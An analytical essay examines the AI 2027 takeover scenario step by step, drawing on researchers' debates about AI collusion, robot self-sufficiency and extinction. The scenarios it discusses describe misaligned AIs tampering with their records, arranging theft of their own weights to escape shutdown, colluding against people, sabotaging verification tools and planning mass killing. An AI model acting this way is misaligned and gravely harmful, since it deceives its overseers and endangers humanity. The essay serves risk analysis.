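A company that is one month behind and has an alignment tax of four months would get its friendly AI five months late. That is probably too late on Kokotajlo's view and soon enough on Davidson's.

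Davidson would have the better case if takeover depended only on factories, but Agent-5 gains power in Washington much sooner than it gains robots. Agent-5 starts work in November 2027, and the special economic zones reach a million robots a month only at the end of 2028. A friendly AI six months behind would arrive in about May 2028, with much of the building still to come. By then, however, the company that made it would need contracts, electricity and perhaps legal protection from officials who already depend on Agent-5. The length of the delay may matter less than whether the company is still independent when its AI is ready.

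Davidson similarly thought Buterin's argument should make people happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and that it was a reason to oppose merging all the projects into one. Kokotajlo also worried about relying on a single dominant AI, but his preferred solution was for countries to govern AI development together. The White House's contingency plan would do what Davidson warned against by putting half the world's computing power behind a misaligned AI.

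### Whether a misaligned AI would deal with people

Lukas Finnveden generalized the scenario's case for collusion. He wrote that if there are several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they will probably be able and motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide what they win.

Another participant, GideonF, wasn't sure. One misaligned AI might do better by using humanity's resources to defeat the others, in return for 80% of everything humanity could ever reach in space, than by splitting it three ways with its fellow AIs. Let *p* be the chance that the deal with humans succeeds and they honour it, and *q* the same chance for the deal with the AIs. If the AI simply wants as much as possible, the human offer is better when

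0.8 × p > ⅓ × q

so it is better whenever *p* is more than about 42% of *q*. People could be less than half as reliable as the other AIs and still make the better partners. If they offered only 10%, however, *p* would have to be more than three times *q*. Finnveden thought humanity was unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share, and so wouldn't put this outcome in a scenario meant to show one of his few most likely futures.

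Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither check that it meant to comply nor force it to. He argued that it would betray them once they stopped being useful. If they asked it for tools to verify its promises, it would build those tools to fail. Even a mathematical proof wouldn't help, because the AI could exploit errors in the proof-checking software or mislead people about what the proof showed.

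Ruthenis's argument is strong when the gap in ability is very large. It is also a problem for the deal between the AIs, since the weaker DeepCent-2 has to verify something that Agent-5 helped to design. DeepCent-2 has some protection because it helps with the design and its own chips change over gradually. People might be able to use some of the same protections with an AI only slightly cleverer than they are, but probably not with Agent-5.

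Davidson asked why AIs would always side with one another, when a single defector could inform on all the rest. People can promise a defector a reward through courts and laws that they intend to keep. Misaligned AIs that plot together are already lying and breaking the law, so each has reason to doubt the others. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. He added that a small share of space might satisfy an AI if each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last, and that a few people could make the offer without the rest of humanity agreeing.

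Finnveden conceded some of this, but put the chance that people would make the necessary offers below 50%, even if large offers would prevent a takeover. He also thought the AIs would try to ensure that each kept some power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. Once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge which one was telling the truth when one accused another. Davidson thought there might still be evidence people could understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of a data centre.

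Even if an AI accepted a deal with people, it might defeat its rivals and then break its word, as Ruthenis expects. That would differ from the race ending as written, because Consensus-1 would not exist, but people would still have lost control.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence for Finnveden's view that AIs will find ways to communicate, since the agents exchanged messages despite their supposed isolation. It is weaker evidence that rival AIs would collude, because these agents all came from OpenAI and were taking the same test, so they had no reason to take different sides.

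### Three companies a month apart

Harms thinks it is very wrong to treat the race as one leader with competitors three or more months behind. Researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal information. MIRI's commentary notes that OpenAI once had a clear lead but had lost it by April 2025. Harms expects rivals to be less than two months behind in January 2027 and would not be surprised if China were level or ahead by August. He also doubts that a company could keep its best model secret for long, because it needs releases to attract investors and staff.

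The AI Futures Project has moved somewhat closer to this view. At the start of 2026, it saw a few American companies competing for the lead and thought this would probably continue through 2027. However, outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them use, which excludes shelved models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

The project's 2026 scenario of a one-month lead shows how a closer race might go. Steven wrote it in a research training programme, with Kokotajlo and Lifland closely involved. OpenBrain's two American rivals are NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. In the spring of 2027 a NeuroMorph model speeds up a hospital's medication software by removing a safety check, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris at first accepts slower progress rather than let its AI reason in a form that people can't read. It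 allows such reasoning only when NeuroMorph's research into reading AI systems' internal activity makes it safer, and Elaris's next model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.

When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against people, but Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it points out whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House still decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, has OpenBrain shut it down, and then moves most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

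Agent-4 has prepared for this by using its control over much of OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and then allying with the leading Chinese AI. Later it publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, and over a dozen countries start running it. The two misaligned AIs estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal instead. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. A new Consensus-1 enforces the terms, and humanity survives and keeps Earth.

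In this version, the misaligned AIs ally with each other first, as Finnveden expected, and bargain with the human side only when they are likely to lose. One loyal AI is enough to change the outcome from extinction to a settlement, even though it starts out weaker than Agent-4. It recovers because the government believes it and gives it computing power, so the result also depends on people making a better decision than the committee makes at step 2.

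The scenario can't show how likely any of this is, because it assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in AI 2027. Steven says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises. He also admitted that the original slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 accepts being shut down without a fight.

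Steven expects a loyal AI to benefit from telling the truth and having people on its side. A misaligned AI can break laws and cause harm without asking anyone, which helps it most where attack is easier than defence. He thought Agent-4 and its ally would eventually have succeeded if Elara-3 had taken longer to overtake them.

### When every company makes the same mistake

A close race produces more AIs that could defend people, but those AIs would have to be aligned. Abram Demski, another participant in the 2025 discussion, doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would help much, because they would all train AI with similar methods and data. He argued that if their AIs formed a coalition, the AIs could fail to produce defensive technology that got in their way, or produce poor versions of it.

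OpenBrain's failure would itself be evidence about the other companies. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment is equally likely to be easy, in which case each company has a 60% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has 5%. Before anyone tries, each company's chance is 32.5%. If OpenBrain fails, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to about 70%:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 0.70

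The table compares this case with one in which each company has a 32.5% chance whatever happens at the others.

| Number of rivals | Chance that at least one is aligned, if companies fail independently | The same chance, if alignment is easy or hard for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 21% |
| 3 | 69% | 38% |
| 10 | 98% | 58% |

With three close rivals, the shared difficulty cuts the chance that at least one is loyal from 69% to 38%. The table also counts a loyal AI as a success even if it is too far behind or nobody believes it.

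Real companies seem to share some problems. The break-ins of 2026 involved both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They are weak evidence about whether the models had similar goals, because badly contained tests were part of the cause. But two companies with different safety teams had similar problems within a few months, so a forecaster who treats their chances of success as independent is probably too optimistic.

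Competition can also lower every company's chance of aligning its AI at once. A company with a one-month lead has less time for safety work than one with a three-month lead, and a rival that gives up speed for alignment may fall too far behind to matter. Steven gave this effect little weight because the original OpenBrain uses only 3% of its computing power on alignment, so a tighter race can't cut much more. The effect could be larger for a company like Elaris, which uses 7%.

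Harms expects fiercer competition than the AI Futures Project does, but that doesn't reassure him. He thinks there could be several AI factions by 2028, either Chinese and American or from rival American companies, which would avoid open war and settle their differences among themselves. He still considers the race ending the only realistic one of the scenario's two endings.

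## Step 6: robots make humans unnecessary

In the race ending, people lose control of AI around the end of 2027 but live until the middle of 2030. For much of that time, the AI depends on them to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. If they all died, the data centres would soon shut down. Before the AI can safely kill everyone, it needs robots that can do all of this work.

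### Why the AI waits

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes a milestone for this step, a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. She thinks AI could plausibly reach it within five to ten years. She later debated the idea with journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Her test is whether, if a plague killed everyone, the AIs could keep their power stations running, repair whatever broke, and eventually mine quartz and turn it into new chips. Cotra thinks AIs would need to reach this point to carry out full human extinction.

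On AXRP, Filan asked why a superintelligence would take more than two years to act. Lifland answered that it would lose little by waiting, because the biggest risk is that people take back control, and the scenario's AI knows that this is extremely unlikely. He considers the few galaxies that move out of its reach every year too small a share of the total to matter, though some people argue that this loss would make an AI hurry.

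Suppose an AI that strikes today has a 10% chance of failing to keep its infrastructure running. Another year of building would cut that to 2%, with a 1% chance that people regain control in the meantime. Waiting would then remove eight percentage points of risk and add one. Each further year of building removes less risk, so at some point the AI does better to strike. Lifland admitted that this requires an odd combination, in which the AI is sure it can keep control of people but unsure it can keep its factories running, and that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing. The combination seems reasonable to me, since an AI's success at winning over officials is poor evidence that it can run a copper mine.

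How long the AI waits also depends on how much damage it would accept. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point when machines could barely keep a sector going without people, at a catastrophic loss of output. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. An AI that struck at adequacy would survive but might spend years rebuilding. In the scenario, Consensus-1 strikes when it finds that the remaining humans impede its expansion, a condition close to supremacy.

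### How the robot economy starts

In the special economic zones of 2028, Agent-5 directs its human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Existing factories switch to making robots, which help build better factories. Most of the new capacity goes into expanding production further, so the zones reach a million robots a month by the end of the year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, and that trade with the human economy makes the actual doubling time shorter.

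The scenario's model for rapid robot production is American industry in the Second World War. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander cites Ford's Willow Run factory, which was producing a bomber every hour three years after the American government asked Ford to build it. Ford had almost unlimited money, government support, talented managers and existing factories. Alexander expects a superintelligence to have all of these, since investors would rush to fund it and OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. The scenario assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what took wartime officials three years. Alexander says he is sceptical, but that he has only vague rules of thumb to set against his co-authors' research.

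Another argument is that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. If a robot factory did the same, and its products could build another factory, it could copy itself in under a year. But a car factory uses steel and parts made elsewhere. To copy the whole system, the robots would also have to build more steelworks, mines and parts factories.

Living things copy their whole supply chain. Some plants and insects double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The AI Futures Project uses these examples to argue that robots may eventually double much faster than once a year. The examples show that physics allows very fast growth, but nobody knows how long even a superintelligence would need to design machines that reproduce like living things.

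### Forethought's industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has tried to account for the full supply chain. The AI Futures Project says it basically agrees with Forethought's analysis of the "industrial explosion". In Forethought's podcast interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, the physicist Damon Binder explains an estimate based on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other and so include steelworks and mines. He calculates how fast a self-replicating economy could grow if labour were free, and gets a doubling time of roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

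A simpler calculation shows why free labour matters. Suppose an economy's yearly output is worth a third of its machines and buildings, and all of it goes into building more of them. The stock then grows by a third each year and doubles in about 2.4 years. If robots can run the same machines for three shifts instead of one, and output triples, the stock doubles in one year.

Binder also argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier, and that a fast-growing economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure, since a factory that will be obsolete in two years doesn't need to last fifty.

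In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, autonomous machines copy themselves. In the third, atomically precise manufacturing builds products atom by atom. They discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. In the AI 2027 scenario, 2028 falls in the first phase. The race ending requires the second phase but not the third.

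In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described the first phase, in which superintelligences coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. This is the easiest part of the argument to accept because it requires no new robots. But the annual doubling in Binder's estimate assumes free labour, and labour is free only when robots can do nearly every job. His figure is therefore an estimate of how fast the economy would grow once robots could replace people, and it is little help in predicting how soon they could.

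### Counting the robots

If output starts at a million robots a month and doubles every *T* months, the number built over the next 18 months, in millions, is

(T ÷ ln 2) × (2^(18/T) − 1)

Eighteen months takes the scenario from the end of 2028 to the attack in mid-2030.

| Doubling time | Robots built in 18 months | Monthly output at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 24 million | 1.7 million |
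| One year | 32 million | 2.8 million |
| Six months | 61 million | 8 million |
| Two months | 1.5 billion | 512 million |

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. Lee gives a similar figure for a society in which AI makes every decision and tells human workers what to do. A robot that worked 120 hours a week at half a person's speed would do as much as 1.5 people working 40 hours, so 32 million robots would do the work of 48 million people. If robots wore out after a year, about 24 million would be in service in mid-2030, enough to replace about 37 million workers.

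Even the two slower doubling times give roughly the right number of robots. However, the scenario also has robots and factories filling large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and 32 million robots, or one for every 250 people alive today, doesn't sound like enough for that. A billion robots would require output to double about every two months. The later parts of the story therefore depend on much faster growth than a one-year doubling time, though the killing itself does not.

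Lee's main objection is that the work left for people would be spread across many places. If AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. The same is true of telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a humanoid robot that can do everything. An AI that had automated 99% of its supply chain this way would still depend on people at thousands of sites, any of which might be essential.

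### Robots in 2025

The best recent estimates, from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026), are that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The world also made 570,000 robotic arms, the usual kind of industrial robot, but their output was taking about eight years to double. Most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and people buy them mainly for research or marketing.

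The world also made 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners), or about four million a month in total. A million robots a month is therefore impressive only if the robots can do general physical work.

Denain and Rivière also considered a sudden, enormous rise in demand for robots at the end of 2027, when Agent-5 wins over Washington in AI 2027. On their assumptions, the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year by then. They think 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

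If the scenario's robots are humanoids, production must reach 12 million a year by the end of 2028, a sixtyfold increase in twelve months. The fastest wartime case in the Epoch report is American synthetic rubber, whose output grew 4.65-fold a year. The gap is large, but Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots.

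In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process 2 to 10 times faster than anything in the past. At that rate, the three years in the Epoch report would shrink to between four and eighteen months. The scenario's twelve months fall within that range, though four months would be too short to build many factories. In the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, Kokotajlo guessed that output would reach a billion humanoids a year, over 80 times the rate in his own scenario, within about a year of superintelligence.

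### Parts, power and chips

By weight, robots look easy to make. Todd points out that the world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each. Converting half that capacity, by weight, to 80 kg robots would produce about 840 million robots a year. The scenario's 12 million would take less than 2% of the world's car-making capacity.

But robots need different parts. According to the Epoch report, the tightest constraint is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The scenario needs 24 times that. Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible by 2030 if demand surges. Reducers don't require the clean rooms that chips do, so an AI with money and good designs should be able to expand production,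 but doing it within a year would be hard.

The factories are a smaller problem. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and up to 120,000 to run them. China can build a factory in six to nine months, while Western countries usually need two years or more. American carmakers can refit an existing plant in six to ten months, which would take most of 2028.

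Electricity for the robots is not a serious obstacle either. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's humanoid at 0.3 kW, so 32 million robots would draw about 10 GW, less than 1% of the American generating capacity that the AI Futures Project assumes for 2026. The mines, smelters and chip plants would need far more, and somebody would have to build power stations to supply them.

The strongest objection concerns chipmaking. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on exactly this knowledge, and that a generally capable AI could learn what was missing by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing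 if the AI has already run chip plants alongside people for two years than if it takes them over overnight. An AI could also stockpile chips to use while it learned, but it could not put off repairing a power station in the same way.

Robots also break down. A commenter on Todd's post calculated that a car running as many hours as Todd's robots would cover about a million miles in three years and need around 22 times the usual maintenance. If robots can't yet repair other robots, more robots need more human mechanics, so the AI depends more on people as it expands.

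Cotra thinks superintelligences might avoid most of these problems by directing laboratory research until it produced small, partly biological machines that copied themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could require a new kind of technology that would take decades to develop.

### Permits and slow adoption

The special economic zones exist to remove the legal obstacles, and governments accept them because of the race. Alexander compares an economy growing 50% a year with one growing 25% a year because its government held back. If they started at the same size, the first would be about two and a half times as large as the second after five years. Binder similarly argues that competition makes restraint unstable. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the industrial explosion, and could win it even after losing the race to build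 the AI.

Inference Magazine's review calls the scenario's pace of automation unprecedented and notes that most industrial revolutions added only 0.5–1% a year to productivity. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose small wheeled robots were delivering lunches on a university campus six years before the debate. The robots seemed to work well and to need no breakthrough, and the company grew, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He suspects the reasons are reliability, repairs and thin profits.

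AI 2027 responds that past technologies spread slowly because people had to work out how to use them and whether they were profitable. In its scenario, superintelligence exists first and then acts on an otherwise unchanged economy. Both governments waive the rules to speed up their military buildup, and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in special economic zones. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to hold the robots back, but poor reliability still could, because an elbow motor that wears out in a week would wear out just as quickly in these zones.

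### If the robots come late

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, with less than a 10% chance in the next twenty and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Neither was assuming steps 1 to 5, which give a superintelligence the help of the two largest economies. Assuming those steps should make their dates earlier. Even so, on the scenario's timetable, I find self-sufficiency doubtful by mid-2030 and much easier to believe by 2040.

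If the robot economy arrived later than in the scenario, that would not prevent the takeover, which happens before most of the robots exist. But the AI would need human workers for longer, and people would stay alive for longer. Engineers could refuse to repair a data centre, and officials could cut its power. They would have to want to, though, and in the scenario people trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery.

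Suppose people have a 2% chance each year of discovering the truth and managing to act on it. The chance that they do so at some point would be about 5% over the scenario's two and a half years, 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. The yearly chance would probably fall as people forgot how to run things without AI, so the figures for ten and fifty years are probably too high. But a delay of decades would also leave time for several changes of government, and for mistakes by an AI that has never run a civilisation before.

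The AI might also attack before robots can replace human workers. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, as Lifland recalled it on AXRP, an AI releases a biological weapon before it is self-sufficient and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help it. Forty million workers would be about half a percent of humanity, so an AI could in principle keep the people it needs and kill nearly everyone else. The workers would have to be the right people in the right places, and they would need farmers and doctors to support them. Cotra worries most about the point at which an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because it could then coerce enough people or recruit enough volunteers.

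## Step 7: the AI kills nearly everyone

By the middle of 2030, Consensus-1 no longer needs human workers, and people have no way to stop it. The race ending as written also requires that it want them dead and that an attack on eight billion people succeed. Lifland treats its ability to kill them as more or less settled by then, but he is less sure it would want to.

### People in the way

In AI 2027, Consensus-1 has no grudge against people, but it needs space, energy and materials to pursue the drives it inherited from Agent-4. By early 2030, the only room left is in areas where people live. For about three months it builds around them, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, but then it finds them too much of an obstacle.

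The scenario doesn't specify how much people were slowing the AI down, and the AI's motive for killing them depends entirely on that. Three months is also a short trial for an AI that has just spent two and a half years securing its position.

After the killing, Consensus-1 keeps some traces of humanity. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or possible revival. Bioengineered creatures, about as close to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in something like offices and excitedly approve of everything the AI does. This satisfies some of Agent-4's drives without requiring actual people.

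*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all the sentient life that began on Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also expects that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power and no reason to keep people alive, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the living world apart for materials. But he doubts that the AIs would be completely indifferent.

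### What it would cost to spare people

Lifland told AXRP that when the scenario was written, many of its authors were close to 50% on whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. His own figure is below 50% because he thinks sparing people would set the AI back very little. It could, for example, move everyone to Antarctica and carry on building almost as fast. He could imagine it deciding that human bodies were a nuisance or a small risk and keeping only the brain scans, but even so, sparing people didn't seem to him like much of a setback for the AI.

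Greenblatt tries to put a figure on the price. Keeping people alive through the industrial expansion would probably slow it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would cost the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would probably also cost less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds running on computers, might cost a trillionth. If *v* is the share of its resources that the AI would give up to keep people alive, and *c* is the share that doing so would cost, it spares them when

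v > c

and *c* is less than 0.000000001. In the scenario, Consensus-1 has already waited about thirty months, so one more month would have lengthened the wait by about 3%.

An AI might spare humanity for two kinds of reason. It might care about people very slightly, because training left some trace of concern. Or it might expect to get something in return. The AI could one day meet aliens who would reward it for having spared humanity. It could also engage in acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants, because each can work out that the other is reasoning in the same way. Lifland mentioned such a trade with aliens who care about humans. Greenblatt adds trade with humans in other branches of the universe who did solve alignment, and the possibility that the AI spares people because it suspects it is living in a simulation.

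This sounds far-fetched as a reason for anyone to survive. Greenblatt argues that sparing humans would take so few resources that a tiny fraction of all the beings with any power could compensate the AI for it. He admits that the AI would have to take such trades seriously, which isn't obvious. Humans couldn't compensate the AI themselves. At step 5 they could at least offer one AI a share of the future in return for help against the others, but by 2030 Consensus-1 has no rivals and nothing to gain from an ally.

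### Whether a little concern is enough

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about people is different from spending a slight share of one's resources on them. A billionth of everything the AI could reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples. Similarly, an AI could sincerely prefer that people live and still choose the galaxy over saving them every time.

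Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. By slight caring he means a willingness to give up the billionth when faced with the choice. He considers such kindness fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter thought a superintelligence was very unlikely to have this human trait, because a more general form of it would damage the AI's abilities.

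The reply describes the sort of AI that would spare people, but gives little evidence that training would produce one. People refuse to kill for a galaxy largely because they have a rule against killing, whatever the reward, and an AI could learn such a rule from human writing. In the scenario, though, agency training weakens such rules. Anyone who accepts step 1 as written should therefore expect less mercy at step 7 than someone who imagines milder misalignment.

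Another reader, commenting on the Redwood Research page, put the chance that a misaligned AI would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%, mostly from trade with aliens and only about 1% from preferences learned in training. The reader argued that if developers instilled real concern for people, there would probably be no takeover. A botched attempt would more likely produce crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day, which is close to the approving office creatures in AI 2027.

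### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay was costly to it. Several AIs might be racing each other to expand, so that none could afford to hold back. Or the AI might simply never get round to such a minor priority, as large organisations often don't. That leaves

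0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is sufficient. He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would usually overcome these obstacles. Allowing for this, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

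Growth is only one of the ways people could die, and he estimates the others separately.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die |
| The AI actively wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

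Together these give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

Greenblatt defines death and extinction broadly. Death includes uploading someone who wouldn't have agreed to it, and altering a person without consent until they are effectively someone else, so the victims whose brains Consensus-1 stores count as dead. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He also thinks that whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 90% probably shouldn't change what anyone does about AI, since a takeover would be terrible either way.

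The 25% covers AI takeovers of every kind, but Consensus-1 took power without a fight, so it doesn't need to kill people to win. It is also patient and has no competitors to race, which rules out two of Greenblatt's three reasons why a small motive might fail. These differences suggest a figure below 25%. But the 85% he starts from seems much too high for an AI descended from Agent-4, which has almost no concern for people. If the sceptical reader's 10–15% is used instead, the expansion would be far more likely than not to kill everyone. Lifland's answer falls between these two estimates, and which estimate is right depends mostly on how much of the original helpful character survives training.

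### RAND's attempt to find a way to do it

In the scenario, Consensus-1 infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases before anybody notices, and drones hunt down the survivors.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has studied whether an AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described it in the May 2025 Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tried to disprove it by working through nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill people, and they counted an attempt as successful only if it killed everyone.

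The team thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

Disease was a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought an AI could probably come closer to killing everyone. Its main difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves.

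Ordinary global warming would also leave survivors, who could move towards the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise that production without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The AI would need four things: the intention to cause extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Vermeer's team thinks the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. The Sociable, a technology news site, summarises the report as finding that extinction is currently unlikely, but that an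 AI with enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions could still do great damage.

By 2030 Consensus-1 has everything on Vermeer's list except, perhaps, the aim of killing everyone. At step 4 officials gave it control and believed what it told them, and at step 6 robots freed it from needing people. Its drones can also reach isolated communities. The RAND study is good evidence that an AI in 2025 could not have killed everyone, and that a rogue AI without an industrial base would struggle to do so. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that has completed the first six steps.

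RAND also set a stricter test than the race ending requires. If one person in 10,000 survived, RAND would count the attack as a failure, but the outcome would closely match the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies.

### Buterin's case for defence

In his July 2025 response, Vitalik Buterin doesn't dispute the AI's motive, but he thinks the attack would probably fail. His reason is the objection described in step 4, that the scenario strengthens only the leading AI.

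His main example is airborne disease. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Buterin suggests that better ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of four. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could cut it by three, and even a crude strengthening of the immune system by 1.5. If these effects multiply, the total reduction is

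4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to 15 others would then pass to about 0.8 on average, so it would die out. Buterin thinks the combination would stop even measles, and that much better numbers are possible.

Testing is the weak point. The disease in the scenario spreads without symptoms, so if the tests miss it, nobody stays at home and transmission is reduced only by a factor of 4 × 1.5, or 6. Each person would then infect 2.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing. Buterin proposes constantly sampling the environment for new genetic sequences, which common PCR tests can't do because they detect only known ones. Such a system should also catch agents that are harmful only in combination. Most of the protection therefore depends on a network of sensors and on its operators reporting the results truthfully.

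Buterin also argues that the scenario's own technology would make people harder to kill. AI 2027 forecasts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and lists nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. He finds it implausible that nobody in such a world would have a wearable device that could make and inject a treatment on the spot, even against an unfamiliar infection or poison. He also imagines an automatic process that goes straight from the discovery of a new pathogen to instructions for the immune system. He accepts that these measures wouldn't stop some of the scenario's weapons, such as mosquito-sized killer drones, but doubts that drones could give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

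Buterin says the defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and at least some of them must not be controlled by Consensus-1. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare, a problem he hoped personal AI assistants would help with at step 4.

Buterin spends longest on hacking. He expects defenders to win in the end, though many security experts think attackers will always find a way in. If everyone has excellent bug-finding AIs, developers can find the flaws in their software before releasing it. Some bugs would remain, mostly in unimportant programs or where people aren't clear about what they want, but he thinks the systems that keep people alive could be close to flawless. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times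 human speed can't write secure code, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario assumes.

That argument is good, but the copies in the race ending all work for the attacker. If the first four steps have happened, Buterin's first and third conditions have largely failed, and software that Consensus-1 wrote is secure only against attackers other than Consensus-1. Kokotajlo would accept the wearable device if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Otherwise, as at step 5, the AIs that people relied on for protection could quietly neglect to protect them.

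### A better plan, or a messier war

Buterin argued that each of the AI's tools was unreliable. In the discussion that Kokotajlo opened, Abram Demski made a broader objection: a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could name. If he is right, showing that one plan fails does little to lower the overall chance, just as showing that one goal is far-fetched did little at step 1.

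The objection can't be tested, and it would apply equally to any defence anyone proposed. Being cleverer doesn't make everything possible either, and RAND's work on nuclear weapons shows that killing the last few people is a hard physical problem even with enormous destructive power. But Consensus-1 also has robots, drones and as much time as it wants. Gavin Runeblade, another participant, suspected that arguments about particular methods are a proxy for disagreement about how much smarter than humans a superintelligence would be.

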